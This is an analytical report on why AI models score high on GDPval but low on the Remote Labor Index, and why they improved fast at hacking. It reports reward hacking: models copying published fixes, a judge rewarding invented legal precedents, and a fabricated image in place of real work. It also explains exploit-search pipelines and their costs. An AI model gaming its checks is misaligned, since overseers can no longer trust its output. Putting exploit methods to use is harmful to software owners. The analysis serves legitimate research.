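The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could have used it to tell which of two models was better, but not to estimate how much freelance work AI could take over. The judge had seemed accurate until the Center used it on models whose work was more polished, so a grader that agrees with people about older models may still overrate newer ones.

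### Longer projects were no harder

Models fail more often on software tasks that take people longer, and METR's time horizon depends on that pattern. The Center did not find the pattern on the Index, where success rates were flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer.

This would make the slope β in METR's formula close to zero or slightly negative. Doubling the length of a project would then barely change the odds of success, and there would be no meaningful length at which a model succeeds half the time. The Center concluded that it could not calculate a time horizon for this kind of work.

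Its examples show that the models' success depends more on what the work consists of than on how long it takes a person. The models could not transcribe a piece of music or playtest a real-time game, though either can be quick for a skilled person. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would have taken a person hours.

The data are too limited to rule out a gentle decline in success as projects get longer. Freelancers reported their own hours, about a sixth of the projects have no recorded time, and even Fable 5 had only about 38 successes across all project lengths. A steep decline would probably still have been visible. With a slope of 0.6, the odds of success on a 32-hour project would be about one-eleventh of those on a 2-hour project.

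### GDPval

OpenAI introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product, on 25 September 2025. *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a way to track how well models do economically valuable work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (*GDPval*, 2025) chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. These 44 occupations include software developers, compliance officers and real-estate brokers.

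Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, any files the worker needs, and the expert's finished work. At least three other people reviewed every task. OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for human grading. The median task in that group takes an expert 5 hours.

Experts in the same occupation graded each task by reading the request and the files, then ranking unlabelled deliverables from people and models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's result on one task rests on nine comparisons. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

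In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% wins or ties, which was already close to parity with the experts. At parity, the AI and the expert would win equally often, so wins plus ties would come to 50% plus half the share of ties. By the release of GPT-5.5, several models were far above parity. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

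Scores this high leave little room to measure further progress, and OpenAI has since built a harder internal test, GDPval v2, from long projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on this test. That gain doesn't show how close either model is to an expert on longer work, because it could be a rise from 30% to 36% or from 85% to 91%.

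### How far the experts agreed

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured how often two experts gave the same verdict on the same piece of work. They scored a preference for the AI as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

where H₁ and H₂ are the two experts' scores. Opposite preferences count as 0, and a preference paired with a tie counts as 0.5. The result was 71%. Two people who tossed coins to choose a winner would reach 50%, so the experts were closer to coin-tossing than to full agreement.

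Professionals often disagree about which of two deliverables is better, so a single verdict is weak evidence. GDPval's averages still have value because errors in individual verdicts partly cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. When other experts reviewed the cases GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work better than the human's 23% of the time. Their most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. They called about 29% unfit for use, including roughly 3% that would have been dangerous or seriously harmful.

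OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. This is a different check from the one the Center ran. A grader can agree with people in most cases and still consistently favour the AI. OpenAI found that its grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it marked the work of strong OpenAI models.

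### What made GDPval tasks harder

Models won most often on tasks that take an expert less than 2 hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Task length made no such difference on the Remote Labor Index.

Giving GPT-5 less guidance also hurt its performance. In one experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints such as where to find a figure or how to format the result. GPT-5 then had particular trouble working out the context. The experiment covered only one model and used an early version of the task set, but it suggests that success on GDPval depends partly on how carefully experts wrote the requests.

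More checking helped, as it did on the Index. GPT-5 had left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. The researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them. They also had it produce four versions, and another copy of GPT-5 picked the best. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. But the win rate rose by only about 5 percentage points, so careless presentation was a small part of the gap between GPT-5 and the experts.

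### Why one model can score 85% and 6%

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 23 freelance fields, with much design, video, audio and 3D work | 44 salaried occupations, with much research, writing and software work |
| Median human time | 11.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Context | A full brief and all the files | A detailed request and all the files |
| Judges | Trained evaluators who know which work is the AI's | Experts in the occupation who are not told |
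| Success | As good as the freelancer's work and acceptable to a client | Ranked equal to or above the expert's work |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 84.9% |

A lack of context cannot explain the gap, because both tests supply the context that the work requires. Mazeika and colleagues removed any project that needed outside information. Length probably doesn't explain the gap either. The median project in the Index is about twice as long as the median in the other test, but the models did no better on the Index's short projects than on its long ones.

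The different standards for success explain less of the gap between 85% and 6% than one might expect. An Index project fails if one serious flaw makes the result unusable, and projects with more files have more places for such a flaw. But GDPval is also strict, since usable work counts as a loss if the expert's is better. The Index's judges may also have been harder on work they knew to be the AI's, but their bias would have to be very large to explain the gap.

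That leaves the kind of work as the most likely main cause. A typical GDPval deliverable is a single file, often a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many Index projects require the model to build something in 3D, animate it or make it playable, then judge by eye or ear whether it is good enough. The successes of 2025 fit this explanation, since they were mostly in sound, single images, text and code. Researchers could test it by having GDPval's experts grade the Index's projects blind, which would separate the effect of the kind of work from the effect of how it is judged.

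### What "underperforming" can mean

GDPval scores above 80% show that AI models can do some office work well. When someone has defined the task, gathered the files and asked for a document, graders usually find the best models' work at least as good as an experienced professional's. A score of 15.8% on the Index does not mean that AI can do 15.8% of a freelancer's job or of all remote work. Both tests leave out work that depends on dealing with clients or colleagues, which is a large part of many jobs.

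The claim that models underperform is much stronger for finished work that needs no checking. Models are not fully dependable even on small, precise questions. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on AA-AnalystAgent, the spreadsheet test, correctly on all five attempts, and got each of the others wrong at least once.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what such failures cost. Suppose an expert has the model try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

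T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the expert's review time, H the time the expert would need alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. On the graded tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 39%. This gives a T of about 360 minutes, so the expert would work 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

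A model as fast as GPT-5 breaks even at a w of about 28%. With a w of 85%, the expert would work about 2.3 times as fast. Even if the model never failed, the gain would be only about 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking its work. These figures leave out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, and they assume that review never gets faster. But they show how a model that works 90 times as fast as an expert can save an employer very little as long as a person has to read everything it produces.

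## First explanation: models train best on tasks a computer can check

Slow human review limits how developers can train models, as well as how much an employer can save. A model that learns by practice needs every attempt graded. A program can quickly confirm that an exploit worked, but a lawyer may need an hour to judge a memo, and another lawyer may disagree. According to this explanation, models are better at hacking than at office work because developers can give them far more practice at hacking and grade it more reliably.

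### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but little practice at completing tasks. It gets much of that practice later, through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training software adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If a program computes the reward by checking the result, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

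One common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company Xiaomi used it to train two models, and its LLM-Core team describes the process in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
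3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

The third step is a single subtraction:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, R̄ is the group's average reward, and Aᵢ is the advantage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to recover a flag and two succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Other results would give different values:

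| Successes out of 8 | Average reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, they get the same score, even if one came very close and another was hopeless. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all eight succeed. Xiaomi's software filters out both kinds of group.

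Every step of a successful attempt gets the same credit, including the wasted ones. Wasted steps also appear in failed attempts, so their effects partly cancel out over many groups.

The method therefore works best on tasks that a model sometimes solves. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

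1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

Xiaomi used groups of 16, which gives these results:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the group is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts will rarely learn from it. Once it succeeds one time in ten, groups of attempts it can learn from are about 50 times as common. Progress on a hard task can therefore be very slow at first and then suddenly speed up.

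### Why security tasks fit

A successful attack often ends in an event that a program can detect, such as the target crashing, a hidden flag appearing, or an ordinary user gaining an administrator's powers. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes training on the last of these, where the main reward is a yes-or-no check that the agent has gained full control of a Linux machine. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyber ranges suit reinforcement learning because a program can detect when an attack succeeds.

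Programs can also measure partial progress. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test that divides exploit-building into 16 abilities and checks each one without a human or AI judge. A developer could use the same kind of scoring in training. Attempts that fell short of full control would then earn different rewards depending on how far they got, and the model could learn from them.

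Practice tasks are also plentiful. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches open-source software for faults, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws. Capture-the-flag challenges, which are staged hacking exercises, are another source. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) presents software that turns a public challenge into a working practice environment in half a second on average, a task that can take an expert up to an hour by hand.

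Fast checking matters because training requires grading so many attempts. In each training step, Xiaomi's models made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 in total. The Remote Labor Index's judges averaged 11.4 minutes per comparison. At that rate, one judge would need about 4,800 hours, more than two working years, to grade a single step.

Automatic checks can still go wrong, because a large program may crash in dozens of ways unrelated to the flaw a model is supposed to reproduce. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a check that accepts a crash only if the type of fault and its location both match the original report. The Xiaomi team decided against using AI judges because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt.

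A recovered flag can also be misleading. ExploitGym, a test built from 898 known flaws, asks a model to exploit a particular flaw and recover a flag. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview recovered 226 flags but used the intended flaw in only 157 cases. Another way in is just as useful to an attacker, so a model that learned from those successes would still be learning to hack. But a model that finds another way to get a high mark for a memo may not have learned to write better memos.

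This explanation fits complete attacks on real organisations less well. Zhuo and colleagues point out that data on complex attacks are hard to obtain, partly because releasing them raises ethical problems. They add that models have little experience with specialist security tools and that attackers keep changing their methods. Models can therefore get plenty of practice at single skills from known flaws and staged challenges, but less at long intrusions. Yet both Astra models took over Zero Energy, so either OpenAI found a way to give them practice at long attacks or much of the skill carried over from other training.

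### When the reward is an opinion

A program can count the pages of a legal memo and confirm that the cited cases exist, but it can't check whether the advice is good. The reward for the advice has to come from a lawyer or from a model used in a lawyer's place. A person or a model also has to judge whether a design will look right to a client.

The calculation that rewards successful exploits can then reward bad work. Suppose an AI judge that cannot look up cases marks four legal memos. Three are sound and score 0.6 each. The fourth cites an invented precedent that fits the client's argument perfectly, and scores 0.9. The average is 0.675, so the fourth memo has an advantage of +0.225 and each sound memo has one of −0.075. The update makes invented precedents more likely, and the judge will keep rewarding them. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to deceive,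 because training reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

A judge's random mistakes do less damage to training than consistent ones. If a judge gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time at random, good work passes 80% of the time and bad work passes 20% of the time. Good work still scores higher on average, so the model still improves, but more slowly. A consistent mistake pushes the model in the wrong direction. So the disagreements between GDPval's experts are less worrying for training than the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which is consistently too lenient. GPT-5.5's fake picture of the bathroom is the kind of shortcut that training with a careless judge would encourage, though it is unclear whether training caused it.

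Models also exploit weaknesses in automatic checks. Xiaomi asked its models to repair old versions of public software, and some looked up the published fix instead of working out their own. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the team removed leaked answers, restricted network access and had a separate agent search for loopholes until it found no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run.

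Once developers find a loophole of this kind, they can close it for every later attempt. An AI judge's tendency to overrate confident writing is much harder to find and remove, especially if the people who check the judge share that tendency.

### Has progress been faster where computers can check?

If checkable tasks are easier to train on, models should have improved faster on them once developers began using reinforcement learning heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some support for this. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three: a general index of AI capabilities, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other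 models.

All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and developers have deliberately sought improvement. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check, which its study did not measure. The timing also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers began to let models use much more computing power on each answer over the same few months.

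WeirdML, the measure that did not speed up, complicates the explanation. Models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, and a program scores the results. Epoch suggests that progress may have been steadier because models get only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also warns that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. If Epoch's suggestion is right, progress speeds up on a task that a program can check only when developers also train models on something similar.

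Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence on open-ended work comes from CRUX, a project that tests agents on long, messy tasks. Agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that the agents could not yet do such research, but one round of reviews cannot show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could show whether it is.

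GDPval is evidence against their claim. Professionals grade it using their own judgment, yet the best score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in less than a year. Models have evidently improved quickly at some work that no program can fully check. Difficulty of checking also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.5 did so well on GDPval and so badly on the Remote Labor Index, since both rely on human judgment.

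### By-product or deliberate training?

A rival version of the explanation is that developers did not need to train models to hack. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cybersecurity abilities, and that these abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AISI has come to a similar view.

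The idea is plausible because hacking and programming have a lot in common. A programmer fixing a fault reads unfamiliar code, guesses why it fails and runs an experiment to find out, and an attacker looking for a flaw does much the same. Models have also improved at similar rates in the two fields. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and METR's figure of about 4.2 months for software engineering. A common cause would produce similar rates, but so would separate training in each field.

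Even if Anthropic and AISI are right, automatic checking may still be the underlying cause. Programming is one of the easiest skills for a computer to check, and coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's reinforcement learning. Models could have become better at hacking indirectly, through all that programming practice. They would then do better at skills that resemble programming, such as finding a flaw in a browser, than at skills that resemble it much less, such as drawing a floor plan or designing a ring.

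Anthropic's statement concerns one model, and at least one other developer has trained models to find flaws on purpose. In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues could still describe training agents for such work as underexplored. By October, *MiMo-V2.6* documented a training run in which 4% of the tasks, or about 63 in each step, were security tasks. Each one gave the model a known flaw and asked it to produce an input that triggered it. The results suggest what this practice did and did not achieve:

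| Test | Earlier MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Flash | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | – |
| ExploitBench: build an exploit | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym: build an exploit | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

The small Flash model and the much larger Pro model did equally well at triggering flaws, the skill they had been trained on. Pro scored about twice as high as Flash on one test of building exploits, which goes well beyond triggering a flaw, and three times as high on the other. Training seems to have been enough for triggering flaws, while building exploits depended more on the model's general ability.

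That reading is uncertain because both models scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, which could hide a difference between them. Xiaomi also corrected CyberGym's faulty environments using the method it had developed for its own training tasks. It spent almost three times as much on reinforcement learning for Pro as for Flash. The gains over MiMo-V2.5 Pro could come partly from other changes, such as new training data used before reinforcement learning. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, one with the security tasks and one without.

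General progress and deliberate practice could also reinforce each other. A model that never solves a hard security task cannot learn from it through pass-or-fail rewards. Better coding and reasoning might raise its success rate from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and practice on the task would then begin to work. This could produce sudden jumps like the one in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. On Irregular's hardest private challenges of this type, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, better-chosen training data and better scaffolds. It tested different models with different scaffolds over time, so its figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

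### Can marking lists extend the method?

The best objection to this explanation is that developers may not need a program to check everything. They could divide open-ended work into small yes-or-no questions and have an AI judge answer the ones a program cannot. If the judge is accurate enough, the model can practise office work much as it practises hacking.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes an attempt to do this. Xiaomi built thousands of simulated workplaces with realistic files, databases and business software. Agents explored them and wrote tasks, each with a marking list. Programs check items such as a figure in a database or the format of a file, and an AI judge marks the more open-ended content. The team looked for ambiguous items by comparing repeated verdicts from one judge and verdicts from different judges. It also had models of varying ability try the tasks, so that a reviewing agent could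 find items on which good work failed or incomplete work passed. Finally, it tested whether false solutions made to look right would pass.

For visual design, the marking list covers basics such as whether a website runs, follows the instructions and has a sound layout. The judge then compares the group's designs side by side and rewards those that are clearly better. This suits GRPO, which depends only on how the attempts compare with each other. Choosing the better of two websites may be easier than giving either one a fair mark out of ten.

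The new model did much better than its predecessor on tests of office work:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5 Pro | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench: work across business applications | 16.0 | 53.1 | 50.3 |
| JobBench: tasks that experts most want to delegate | 25.0 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Agents' Last Exam: long professional assignments | 13.2 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

MiMo-V2.6 Pro's rating also rose from 1,107 to 1,673 on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This brought Xiaomi's model close to Claude Opus 5 (1,708) in office work, but it was well behind on ExploitBench, scoring 47.9 against 70.0 for Opus 5. One would expect the opposite if reinforcement learning worked only when a program could check the whole result.

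These results don't show how much of the improvement came from marking lists. The comparison with the older model has the same weakness here as it does for hacking. After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi also trained the model to imitate specialist models, and the final scores include the effect of that stage. Agents' Last Exam was built around verifiable outcomes, so progress on it is weak evidence of progress on work that can't be verified.

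Xiaomi's design scores are more informative about reinforcement learning itself, because the team tracked them during the run. Both models improved at building websites and reproducing images during training, with some ups and downs. However, Xiaomi wrote the design test and based it on the same two kinds of visual task it used in training. An outside designer might have seen less improvement, particularly if the test's graders overrate the same things as the training judge.

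Marking lists are easier to trust when a program has already confirmed that the work functions. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the result of the automatic tests by two scores from an AI judge, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent worked. If four attempts pass the tests and their judge scores multiply to 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the average reward is 0.65. Their advantages, meaning each reward minus the average, are +0.25, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.15. With tests alone, every advantage would be zero, so the judge's scores let the model learn to write better code as well as code that passes. An attempt that fails the tests still gets zero, whatever the judge's scores. Legal memos have no equivalent test, so a persuasive but useless one can still earn a reward.

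Developers also have to decide how to turn a marking list into a reward. If the reward is the share of items met, a report that meets 19 out of 20 items earns 0.95, and correcting the last error adds only 0.05, even if that error makes the report unusable. If only a perfect report earns a reward, most groups may contain no success. A model that meets each of 20 items 70% of the time, independently of the rest, would meet them all about once in 1,250 attempts, so only about 1.3% of its groups of 16 would be useful. Developers can give the most serious errors more weight, but they first have to know which ones those are.

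The list may also leave out what makes work good, a problem the Remote Labor Index reports from a trial of checklists. A model trained on such a list would learn to produce designs that meet every item and still look unprofessional.

Marking lists have extended reinforcement learning to a good deal of office and design work, but Xiaomi, which uses them heavily, still does not rely on them for some of the most open-ended tasks. For those tasks, where a reliable reward was hard to design, the team trained specialist models on examples of good work and had the main model learn from those specialists. Xiaomi names long game-development projects and scientific research among the fields where results were hard to verify during training.

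## Second explanation: an attacker may fail many times before succeeding

Automatic checking can also help a model after training. An agent attacking a copy of a program can see when an attempt fails and try something else, and it needs to succeed only once. An agent writing a report usually submits a single version, and a mistake may go unnoticed until the client reads it. A model equally skilled at both kinds of work would therefore still get better results at hacking.

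The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), calls exploits "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials" and adds that an agent never gets bored. Heelan sets two conditions for this kind of work in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*. The agent must be able to search on its own, covering more possibilities as it uses more tokens, and it must have a fast and accurate way to check a solution without a person.

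Heelan tested the idea with two older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. The agents built more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2's successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the runs alongside it. QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the equivalent part of a major browser, so these figures can't be used to estimate the cost of attacking harder targets.

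### One success or no mistakes

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% after 10 attempts and 99.5% after 50.

A report has to meet all its requirements at once. A model that meets each of n requirements with probability q, independently of the others, has a qⁿ chance of meeting them all. In the earlier example of 20 criteria at 95% each, that chance was 36%. An agent that fails nine times out of ten can therefore succeed more often, if it can keep trying, than one that gets 95% of a report's details right.

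One objection is that an intrusion also has many steps, all of which must succeed. "The Last Ones" has 32, so qⁿ would seem to apply to the attacker as well.

### Why a long attack can still work

Suppose each of 32 steps has a 50% chance of success per try. An agent with one try at each step would finish about once in 4.3 billion attacks. Suppose instead that the agent can tell whether a step has worked, and that a failed try has no consequence except the tokens it uses. With up to six tries per step, the agent passes a given step with probability 1 − 0.5⁶, or 98.4%, and passes all 32 about 60% of the time.

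| Tries allowed per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 2 | 75% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 13% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 60% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 97% |

The extra work is modest, because a step with a 50% chance takes two tries on average. An agent that retries each step until it works would need about 64 tries in total. If it could check only at the end whether the attack had worked, it would have to start again billions of times.

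The feedback therefore has to arrive during the attack, and the agent has to be able to read it. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formally proves a related point, that a check on finished answers does not necessarily help a model choose between intermediate steps. In hacking, the target often supplies intermediate checks, such as whether a password works or a program crashes.

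Real agents can do better than the table suggests, because they learn from a failure instead of repeating the same guess. According to nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, people in 2025 mostly asked a model to read a file and report any flaws, and most of the reports were useless. Agents that run the software can gradually improve an exploit. The security company XBOW found that models gained more from interacting with a live target than from reading its source code, according to CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. AISI also found that recent models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones do.

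### When attempts fail together

All of this arithmetic assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, if a model fails because it doesn't understand something, it will probably fail for the same reason next time. Here are three models that each succeed on 10% of first attempts, averaged over many targets:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance on every target | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
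| 20% chance on half the targets, none on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| Certain success on a tenth of targets, none on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These models would look the same after a single test run on each target, but with retries the first almost always succeeds, while the third does no better.

The same problem weakens the 32-step attack. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of being impossible for the model. With six tries per step, the chance of finishing falls from 60% to about 32%, and even unlimited tries cannot raise it above 52%.

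Repeated scans of the same code can report suspected flaws that a single scan misses. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a library for handling images. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together they reported 243, of which only 56 appeared every time. If all 243 had been equally likely to turn up in each scan, three scans would have reported at least 88% of them and five at least 97%. The actual figures were lower, 75.8% for three scans and 85.7% for five, because some suspected flaws turned up rarely.

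Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, found even less benefit from retries. They had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each, and compared the reports with those of a conventional scanner made by their employer, Snyk. When a configuration found a flaw that Snyk's scanner had also reported, it found that flaw in all five scans 85% of the time. On the largest application, one configuration missed every flaw of a particular type in all five scans. Claude's reports of other flaws were much less consistent, and half of them appeared in only one scan. Some of these may have been real flaws that Snyk's scanner had missed, but in this test retries mostly produced new claims for someone to check.

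Attempts with different models are less likely to fail in the same way. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and scaffold twice each on a real product whose flaws were not public. A review of the results confirmed 265 security flaws. The best combination found 60.4% of them in its two runs, and one flaw in seven was found by only one model.

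### Mistakes the agent can't see

A report would benefit just as much from feedback. The model in the earlier example meets each of 20 requirements 95% of the time, so it meets all 20 about 36% of the time. If reliable feedback showed it each mistake and it could try once more, with the same 95% chance, it would meet any given requirement 99.75% of the time and all 20 about 95% of the time.

Some mistakes in office work are visible in this way, such as the black squares in GPT-5's PDFs. But looking at the page won't reveal that the advice is based on a misunderstanding of the client's business.

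Writing more versions doesn't solve this, because someone still has to work out which ones meet every requirement. If the model wrote ten independent reports, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did, but a random choice would be right only 36% of the time. An expert who reviewed all ten at GDPval's average of 109 minutes each would need about 18 hours, while the average expert on those tasks could do the whole job alone in under seven.

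Researchers have measured this difference between producing a right answer and recognising it. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that, on mathematics problems, the chance that at least one sample was right kept rising past 95% as the model produced more samples. The accuracy of two methods for choosing an answer, majority voting and scoring by another model, levelled off before 100 samples. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that, for 79% of the 186 problems a model got wrong by default, at least one of sixteen further samples was right. On the full set of 441 problems, though, one method for selecting an answer achieved only about an eighth of the possible improvement over a majority vote. The problems in both papers have definite answers, which most reports do not.

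When the checker is unreliable, extra attempts can also do harm, because each one is another chance for bad work to pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier research on programming problems in which the tests sometimes accepted wrong code. Those mistakes limited the accuracy that repeated attempts could reach, and the best number of attempts was often small.

### How a search for flaws works

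Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic turned repeated attempts into a search for unknown flaws:

1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Separate agents each take a different file, starting with the most promising. Each one reads the code, forms suspicions and runs the software to test them.
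3. An agent that finds something writes a report with a demonstration that others can reproduce.
4. Another copy of the model reads the report and filters out trivial flaws.
5. Human specialists check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to the software's maintainers.

For memory errors, a standard tool detects the forbidden operation as it happens, so a mistaken report rarely gets through. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, where the software behaves as written but the design lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm. Nothing crashes, so someone has to decide what the program was supposed to do.

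A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen lesser findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. At $20 a run and one success in a thousand, that is $20,000.

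This formula also shows how a worse model can find flaws for less money. A model with half the success rate and a tenth of the price finds a flaw for a fifth of the cost, provided it can find that flaw at all. Albert Ziegler of XBOW told CyberScoop that cheaper models, given more time, now outperform the most expensive ones on some tasks. Six months earlier, giving them more time had not worked because they got lost on long tasks.

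The success rate per attempt matters a lot when writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. An attacker with Opus 4.6 could still have got an exploit by persisting, but persistence doesn't always work. Even after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the flaws it found that an attacker could trigger remotely.

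Agents can also search more efficiently if they share what they find. Anthropic compared agents working separately with a coordinated team on 15 open-source projects. CyberScoop reports that the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, while the team found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token. The team was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate late in its run. The comparison probably overstates the team's advantage, because the separate agents searched only a limited set of locations. The team's total also depends on another AI agent's judgment of which flaws were new and valid.

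### What a confirmed flaw costs

In the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, using the models cost between $0.01 and $2.90 per confirmed security flaw. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 105 flaws per run at $0.11 each, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 95 at $0.87 each. The product had only about 150 files for the models to examine, and the models tended to overstate how serious the flaws were, so these costs don't apply to a discovery on the scale of the one in OpenBSD.

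Having people check the reports would cost many times what the model charges. Between 5.5% and 34.5% of the security reports in the study did not describe real flaws. If checking one report takes an hour and costs $100, a reviewer would spend between $106 and $153 for each real flaw. Each model had already filtered its own reports, and in doing so the models threw out about a tenth of the real flaws they had found, counting security flaws and ordinary bugs together.

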